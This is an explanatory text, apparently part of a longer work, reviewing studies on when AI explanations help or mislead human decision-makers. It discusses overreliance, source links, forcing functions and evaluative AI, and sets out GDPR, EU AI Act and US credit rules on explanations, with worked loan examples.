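A trial can show that an explanation did not improve decisions without showing why. Loan officers given a chart explaining the AI's advice, for example, may have ignored the chart, misread it, understood it but found it irrelevant, or found it convincing even when the advice was wrong. The right change depends on which of these happened. Making the chart larger might help officers who never look at it, but it would do harm if the chart already leads them to accept wrong advice to refuse a loan.

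Testing quality, comprehension and reliance separately helps distinguish these causes. The table below combines the evidence on those tests but has not been validated as an instrument, so each row is a first guess to check.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | How to check | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes on any measure | People did not read the explanation | Record how long people look at it, especially when they disagree with the AI | Make it quicker to use, or remove it |
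| The explanation is faithful, but people answer questions about it wrongly | It does not fit their cognitive framework | Have people put it in their own words | Change the units, the level of detail or the comparison |
| People answer the questions correctly but decide as before | It does not fit their decision criteria, or there is nothing to gain | Calculate the possible gain from past records | Supply what is missing, or remove it |
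| People follow more advice, both right and wrong | It persuades them | Add a placebo group | Ask for their own answer first, show evidence on both sides, add sources, or remove it |

The table applies only if the explanation has passed its faithfulness tests and the trial was large enough for a result of "no change" to be informative. The third row can also mislead, because people may study an explanation for a comprehension test but skip it when they decide, as in the experiments with plates of food. Reading times from the decision task help to show whether they skipped it.

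### Explanations that people do not read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared explanation formats and found that many participants barely looked at any of them. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw how important each fact about the student was, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

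The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people given that explanation missed the instruction. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the explanation came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already decided. Across the study, people made their final decision in only about half the time when the AI agreed with them. A designer should therefore check how long users spend reading an explanation when the AI disagrees with them before concluding that they ignore it.

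Short reading times don't prove that people were careless. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because the quick cases were easier.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people may skip an explanation that could help them catch an error because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time.

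On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the AI's route appeared as a line on the maze than when they saw only its suggestion. The line made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. When the researchers then wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as those who got no explanation, presumably because following the words through the maze was nearly as tiring as solving it.

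In a further, exploratory test, the line turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, so when people don't read an explanation, the solution may be to change how much time and incentive they have rather than the explanation.

These results explain much about why people don't read explanations, but mazes make explanations unusually easy to use. Every wrong route crossed a wall, so every explanation of a wrong answer contained visible proof of the mistake. Software that can turn the line blue at the wall has already detected that the route is impossible, so a real system with that ability should correct the route before anyone sees it.

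### Explanations that do not let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalize this idea, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. The format matters much less. If an AI highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may be exactly what the model based its answer on, but the reader still can't tell whether the answer is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

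For this reason, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. An explanation that misdescribes how the AI found an answer can still prove the answer right, as when someone guesses the solution to an equation and then shows that it works.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these tests, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence score.

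The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the studies' results were already available. Beating both the person and the AI is also a harder test than improving on advice alone. In the Austrian mushroom experiment, highlighted pictures and example images improved decisions even though they could not prove a mushroom was safe.

A loan officer can check some of the facts behind a recommendation, such as whether a debt is still outstanding, but cannot verify from the screen that the applicant will default. If officers understand a chart but their decisions don't change, the designer should return to the criteria officers weigh and look for facts they can check. But if the calculation from past records shows almost nothing to gain, new content is unlikely to help.

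The simplest way to let people check a language model's answers is to link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers. Some of these answers came with explanations, some with clickable sources, some with both, and some with neither. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though they increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did.

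People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This finding is tentative because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. Still, it is a reason not to polish explanations until they read smoothly, since that could remove the only sign that something is wrong.

Sources have drawbacks too. They may be inaccurate or fail to support the text, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people rarely clicked on them. A written explanation may also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, people with a written explanation consulted the evidence less often, but they returned to it when the explanation seemed weak.

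The layout of sources affects how people use them. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with an AI research assistant, and varied how the assistant displayed its sources. Cards that popped up beside a citation let people easily check a source without losing their place. When answers contained many citations, people scored higher on critical thinking if the sources were in a sidebar, level with the sentences they supported. Those scores came from an automated assessment, so the study cannot show whether the writers caught more errors.

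### Explanations that people misread

If people answer comprehension questions wrongly, the first changes to try are familiar units and plainer labels. Sometimes the user has a mistaken idea about the task that an ordinary explanation does not address. A list of reasons for the AI's choice does not show users what was wrong with the option they would have picked.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, designed explanations that compare the AI's recommendation with the mistake a person is most likely to make. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious people with various goals and abilities. The researchers trained a model to predict the likeliest mistake from choices that laypeople had made without help. Each explanation covered only the differences between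 that mistake and the recommendation. For example, if someone wanted to lose weight and most laypeople would suggest pilates, the explanation might be that running gives more of the cardio exercise that helps with weight loss.

Afterwards, participants answered new questions without AI:

| What people had seen | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct with the AI's help | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
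| No AI | 32% | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary explanations | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with their own first answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

Explanations that contrasted the recommendation with the likely mistake taught people significantly more than ordinary explanations did. But they did not help people use the advice better while they had it, and people accepted wrong recommendations just as often. This is partly because of the design. When the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise, which made the recommendation look good.

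Contrasts therefore suit training and jobs where staff must sometimes decide without the system. Contrasts also require a record of the mistakes users make unaided, which a lender or hospital may not have. The experiment tested participants minutes after the lesson, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can change what people believe about the system as well as what they know about the case. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. About half also saw SHAP explanations, and they found the system more transparent. People who found it more transparent tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either belief gave up more right answers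 to follow wrong advice. When the analysis controlled for both beliefs, people who found the system more transparent tended to give up fewer right answers.

So the same explanation may prompt scrutiny and also weaken the motive for it. Matschak and colleagues emphasise the harm, but the overall association between transparency and switching was almost identical for right advice (coefficient 0.174) and wrong advice (0.173). This pattern matches the last row of the diagnostic table.

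The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the paper's language suggests. The researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured beliefs in a survey after the task, so people who had followed the AI a lot may have rated it more highly for that reason. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

Explanations can also persuade some users more than others. In the student drop-out study, people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues report these figures without a significance test for each group, but an evaluator should still split the results by experience before choosing a remedy. An average over both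 groups would hide that the text gave novices almost no help in telling right advice from wrong.

### Forcing people to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step meant to keep people from quickly accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. With AI advice, the usual versions make people record their own answer before seeing the advice, or make them wait for it.

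Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the best-known test of the forcing steps, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. The steps made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who chooses by user ratings would probably drop the most effective ones.

Forcing also does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the exercise experiment, some people recorded an answer and then read why the AI's choice was better. They accepted wrong advice as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that directly rebutting someone's answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit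 of having made them commit to it. Two sensible remedies can work against each other, which is a reason to test them together if they will be used together.

One way to limit the drawbacks of interrupting people is to do it only when they seem likely to err. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked participants to rate their trust in an AI after each decision. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Giving participants reasons against the AI's advice when trust was high, and reasons for it when trust was low, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance, but pauses did not reduce underreliance.

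This would be hard to copy in a hospital. The groups were small (20 doctors or 30 laypeople for each version), and participants learned the right answer after every case, whereas a doctor may wait days to find out. The system also needed the trust ratings, because the researchers could not predict trust accurately from behaviour, and doctors are unlikely to fill in a rating after every patient.

### Evidence for and against each option

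Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things appears earlier, has proposed a more radical change called evaluative AI. Most systems "recommend and defend", meaning they give an answer and then justify it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that presents competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. A loan officer would see what favours approval and what favours refusal, but would have no recommendation to defer to.

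In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants had no AI, some got a recommendation with or without an explanation, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation. Another group got a recommendation and could also explore alternatives.

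Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. The groups also differed in how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. All the groups with a recommendation needed less than people without AI, and the group that also got an explanation needed the least. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people without AI.

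Benk and Miller call the lowered threshold a "hidden bias", and in their example of a forensic analyst looking for a suspect, it could lead to false accusations. But people without AI were very cautious, so they would have missed many themes that were there. Accepting weaker evidence is a fault only if false alarms do more harm than misses, which depends on the job. On this evidence, evaluative AI takes about two-thirds more time without improving accuracy. The extra time may be justified where an organisation needs an independent human judgement, but it is hard to justify for routine applications.

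An easier version keeps the recommendation and adds the arguments against it. In the false-trust study, people accepted wrong answers less often when explanations gave both sides, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Uncertainty outside the narrative

Some written explanations include a statement about how far to trust the prediction, as the electricity narrative did. Readers then get reassurance from the same fluent text they are supposed to judge. Matschak and colleagues propose visually separating explanations from anything that endorses the advice, and adding a warning where the explanation may be imprecise. They did not test either proposal.

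Kim and colleagues report that some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others do not. Giving students the probability of each option did not help them with law-school questions. Still, in three cases on Fok and Weld's list, a confidence score did as well as an explanation, and it was quicker to read, taking only a second. A separate group shown the score is worth including in any trial, provided the developer has checked that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

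### Removing the explanation

If people still decide no better with a repaired explanation than with the advice alone, the designer should consider removing the explanation, even if users like it. It takes time to read, and it may make users less accurate on the cases where the AI is wrong.

When an AI is much more accurate than its users, a persuasive explanation can look worth keeping. Fok and Weld ask whether the AI should operate alone in such cases, since a person who defers blindly provides no real oversight. An organisation that keeps a person as a safeguard should judge the explanation by the AI errors that person catches.

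Before removing a chart, a lender should check that the trial's confidence interval rules out a gain large enough to justify keeping the chart. If it still helps a data scientist or an applicant who appeals, the lender can take it off the officer's screen and keep it in the file.

### A worked case

Suppose a lender tests a SHAP chart beside its system's recommendations. The officers first record their own decisions. For each group, the lender then looks at 200 applications that the officer would have approved but the system recommends refusing, chosen so that the system is right in 100 and wrong in 100. In 50 of the wrong ones, the system has counted a debt that the applicant has already paid off. A third group sees the chart of a different applicant with similar figures, as a placebo. The numbers are invented.

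| | Advice alone | With the chart | With another applicant's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refusals adopted (of 100) | 60 | 70 | 69 |
| Wrong refusals adopted, debt already paid (of 50) | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong refusals adopted, other reasons (of 50) | 20 | 25 | 24 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Officers who see the chart follow both right and wrong advice more often, and the placebo has almost the same effect, so the chart works by persuasion. Reading times show that officers look at the chart, and most can say which factor mattered most, so neither inattention nor misreading is the main problem.

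The lender then has a few officers think aloud over the wrong refusals. The officers notice that debt has the longest bar in the chart, which persuades them that there is good reason to refuse. Several say they would want to know whether the applicant still owes the money, a fact that would change the decision but that the chart leaves out.

The lender replaces the chart with one line that gives the largest debt, the date of the record and a link to the current balance. Before the retest, it writes down that if the diagnosis is right, officers should reject more refusals based on paid debts, and the other figures should stay about the same. It recruits different officers and includes a new advice-alone group.

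| | Advice alone | With the dated debt record |
|---|---|---|
| Right refusals adopted (of 100) | 61 | 62 |
| Wrong refusals adopted, debt already paid (of 50) | 21 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals adopted, other reasons (of 50) | 19 | 20 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 121 | 136 |

The improvement appears where the lender predicted it, which supports the diagnosis better than a rise in the total would. The total also exaggerates the benefit, because the lender overrepresented paid debts in the trial. If only one in fifty conflicts in normal work involves a paid debt, the new line would correct about six decisions per thousand conflicts.

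The lender might do better still without any explanation. If a current balance is available through a link, the system can fetch it before making a recommendation, so no officer has to catch the error.

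## Explanations given to satisfy a rule or to reassure

A lender may keep an explanation that does not improve anyone's decisions, because it may satisfy a legal duty or make a refused applicant less likely to complain. The vendor that built it can also list it as a product feature. These benefits do not depend on whether the reader learns anything, so neither company has much reason to check.

### Who receives an explanation and who gains from it

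In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) distinguishes an explanation's *audience*, the people who receive it, from its *beneficiary*. Of the eight purposes of transparency that Weller lists, six broadly benefit society if the explanation is faithful, such as helping a developer find faults or letting someone challenge a credit decision. The other two are to make users comfortable enough to keep using the system and to lead them to do something, such as buy a product. In both, the audience is the user but the beneficiary is the company that deploys the system.

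Weller worries that a company could reassure users with a placebic explanation, and points out that it can also cherry-pick a faithful explanation that benefits the company at users' expense.

A supplier can fairly gain from an explanation that also helps the reader. A buyer should ask what the supplier would lose if the explanation stopped helping. A lender that turns away good customers because of wrong records loses their business, so it has some reason to care whether applicants can spot errors. A vendor whose contract requires only a "reasons" panel on the screen would lose nothing if the panel stopped helping readers.

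Explanations can be useless or harmful even when nobody means them to be. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, distinguish *dark patterns*, which designers create to trick people, from *explainability pitfalls*, which are unintended harmful effects. Their example comes from the study that found unwarranted faith in numbers among people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched videos of robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. One robot's only explanation was a display of unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible move was. The researchers had included this robot as a baseline. But people with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to act on them later, while people without one saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

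Ehsan and Riedl note that someone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by exploiting it on purpose, and that incentives to do so can arise when, for example, adoption is put ahead of users' interests. If a lender learns from a trial that a chart makes its officers accept more wrong advice, but keeps the chart because adoption has risen, the lender can no longer call the effect unintended. Ehsan and Riedl recommend training designers to resist such incentives, but they do not test whether this works.

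### What the law requires

A law on explanations can set tests of disclosure (whether the supplier handed over the required information), comprehension (whether the reader can understand it) and ability to act (whether the reader can use it, for example to get a record corrected). Disclosure is the easiest to check from documents, but an explanation can pass that test without helping the reader decide anything.

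The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. The main ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested her credit was very good. When she asked for a proper explanation, the agency claimed the rest was a trade secret.

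The Court ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

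The Court said the main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. People must therefore be able to understand the explanation well enough to act on it, but the ruling does not require anyone to test whether applicants do. It also leaves a gap when a loan officer makes the final decision, because that decision is not fully automated. However, in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. These rules may change, because a separate bill to amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

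The EU AI Act also covers other readers. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. If an explanation makes loan officers accept more wrong advice, it undermines the oversight that Article 14 is meant to secure.

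Companies may be able to show that they comply with these two articles without testing people. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the law presumes a system compliant if it meets official technical standards. By then, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. If the remaining standards require only documents, a test of whether people can act on an explanation could become, in practice, a test of whether information was disclosed.

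Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even when a person, such as a loan officer, uses the output to make the final decision. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

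In July 2026, the European Union postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 will generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a buyer should ask when a system entered service.

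In the United States, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also gives the applicant the right to get a free copy and dispute errors.

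| Rule | Who receives the information | Kind of test | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person an automated decision concerns | Comprehension, so that the person can contest the decision | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Comprehension and appropriate use | December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing it | Ability to act | December 2027 for credit |
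| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Comprehension; the preamble adds the ability to exercise rights | Unclear before December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The refused applicant | Disclosure of the real reasons | Now |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The refused applicant | Disclosure, with the ability to dispute errors | Now |

### The case against after-the-fact explanations

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that lawmakers should not require explanations of the kind LIME and SHAP produce. These methods leave a complex model unchanged and afterward build a simpler one to describe its output. Babic and Cohen contrast this with *interpretable* models, which are simple enough to understand directly.

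They illustrate the difference with an imaginary law school that admits students by test score and college grades. In invented data on 150 applicants, a simple formula makes nine mistakes and a neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains the network's decisions with a straight line that roughly follows its curved boundary between admission and rejection.

Their first objection is that such an explanation can't reliably guide action, because the line fits the network well for average applicants but poorly for unusual ones. A student with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4.

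They also argue that the method does not reveal the actual reasons for a decision. They compare it to a court clerk explaining why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacked one. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have considered the diploma. The school could also need different lines to explain its decisions about different applicants, so two applicants who compared explanations might find that neither line accounted for both results.

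Finally, Babic and Cohen argue that after-the-fact explanations cannot support legal or moral judgement. Blame depends on why someone acted, so an invented reason can lead people to blame the wrong thing. They also treat algorithms themselves as possible objects of blame, but the argument doesn't depend on that view, since a regulator deciding whether to blame a lender also needs to know what the model did.

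The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield disagrees that the reasons given must be the actual ones. As Babic and Cohen report her view, a bank that doesn't know which factors led to a refusal can cite any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low credit score, because the decision only needs to be justifiable. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying in sequence. If the leader slows down because of cloud but gives another acceptable reason, the follower won't know to slow down the next time there is cloud, and they could crash. EU and US law support Babic and Cohen on this point, because the Court requires the principles "actually applied" and the US commentary requires the factors "actually considered or scored".

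Babic and Cohen's argument is strongest against a lender that copies LIME's output into a legal notice without checking it, and weaker against after-the-fact explanations in general. A lender can sincerely give different applicants different explanations, because one may have been rejected for their income and another for their debts. A lender can also change an applicant's data and run the real model again. If the model then approves the loan, the lender can truthfully say that this change would have reversed the decision, without using an approximation. Babic and Cohen accept that letting people experiment with a model this way can have limited benefits, and they direct their criticism at methods like LIME.

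They tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake. They don't propose requiring interpretable models everywhere, because those models are sometimes less accurate.

### Why a duty to explain can help when few people read the result

Defenders of a duty to explain can reply that a notice can be useful even if few people read it. It creates a record, gives people who want to challenge a decision something to challenge, and gives the supplier an incentive to check its model before vouching for the stated reasons.

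In the Austrian case, the agency had given the woman an account of her score, so the Vienna court could compare it with the refusal and find clear signs that the account was wrong. Her challenge produced a ruling that also affects other companies. But the Court of Justice was still clarifying what the agency owed her more than five years after an Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and one case can't show how often a duty to explain improves a supplier's behaviour.

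A false record can also mislead the people who do read it. In Babic and Cohen's hypothetical parole example, campaigners waste their efforts on the judge's supposed reliance on diplomas. A lender under a duty to give reasons might also choose the most respectable-looking ones and leave its model unchanged. The duty therefore constrains the supplier only if someone can compare the stated reasons with what the model does.

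This is a good reason to give the applicant a short notice and keep a separate file for the auditor. The file needs to include the data used, the model version, its output and the stated reasons. It is adequate if the auditor can use it to reproduce the refusal, even if no applicant ever reads it.

### A refused applicant and a list of four factors

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and lists four reasons: debts too high for their income, a short time in their current job, a late payment, and several recent credit applications. The lender's model scored all four factors. Lenders often give reasons in this form.

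The list would satisfy a disclosure test. To act on it, the applicant needs to know what the lender had on file:

| Factor | What the notice should add | What the applicant could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Debts too high for income | Payments of $1,150 a month against an income of $2,500, with the source and date of each debt | Point out that a car loan costing $300 a month has already been paid off |
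| Short time in job | Four months, counted from the start of the current contract | Show six years with the same employer on earlier temporary contracts |
| Late payment | The creditor, the amount and the date | Check whether it happened, and find out when it will stop counting |
| Recent credit applications | Three in six months, with the lenders' names | Notice an application made by someone else in their name |

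An applicant who wants to correct an error needs to know the recorded values, where they came from, and whom to contact. Here the record wrongly included a car loan that had been paid off. Without it, the debt payments are $850 a month, or 34% of income instead of 46%. The applicant could not have found the mistake from the phrase "debts too high" alone.

To *contest the refusal*, the applicant may need to challenge how the lender interpreted a correct fact. The current contract began four months ago, but counting from that date is misleading because the applicant has worked there for six years. The notice should define the factor, describe what the system and the loan officer each did, and explain how to get a person to reconsider. An auditor would need to compare many applicants to find out whether the lender treats one group worse than another, because a notice about a single applicant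 can't show this.

To *change the outcome*, the applicant needs to know a target that would be enough by itself. Suppose the lender reruns the model and finds that it would have approved the loan if debt payments had been $1,000 a month or less, and that changing any one of the other three factors would not have been enough. The notice should then give the $1,000 figure.

Even a correct target can mislead an applicant. The model would also have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $2,875 a month, which would have brought the debt payments down to 40% of income. But an applicant who changed employers to earn that much would start at zero months in the new job, and the model might still refuse. The lender should therefore test the model on changes that people can make, including their side effects. It should also say how long the target will hold, since it may replace or retrain the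 model.

A reviewer can start by making the change that each notice in a sample recommends, running the model again and counting the approvals. This is the same kind of check as for faithfulness.

The reviewer can then randomly assign people to receive either the bare list or the full notice, along with papers a real applicant might have at home, such as a letter confirming that a loan was paid off. Some cases should contain a wrong entry, others a correct fact that the lender has misinterpreted, and the rest should be sound refusals. Participants decide whether to dispute anything, on what grounds and with which document, and what they would change before applying again. The reviewer checks the disputes against the known errors, also counts unfounded disputes, and runs each participant's plan through the model. If the bare list leads 30% of people to a plan that works, a trial would need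 about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with the full notice.

Once the notice is in use, the lender can record how many applicants dispute an entry, how many of them are right, and how many of those who reach the stated target get a loan when they reapply. A low number of disputes could mean either that the records are accurate or that applicants cannot spot the errors in them. The planted errors in the trial help the reviewer judge which is more likely.
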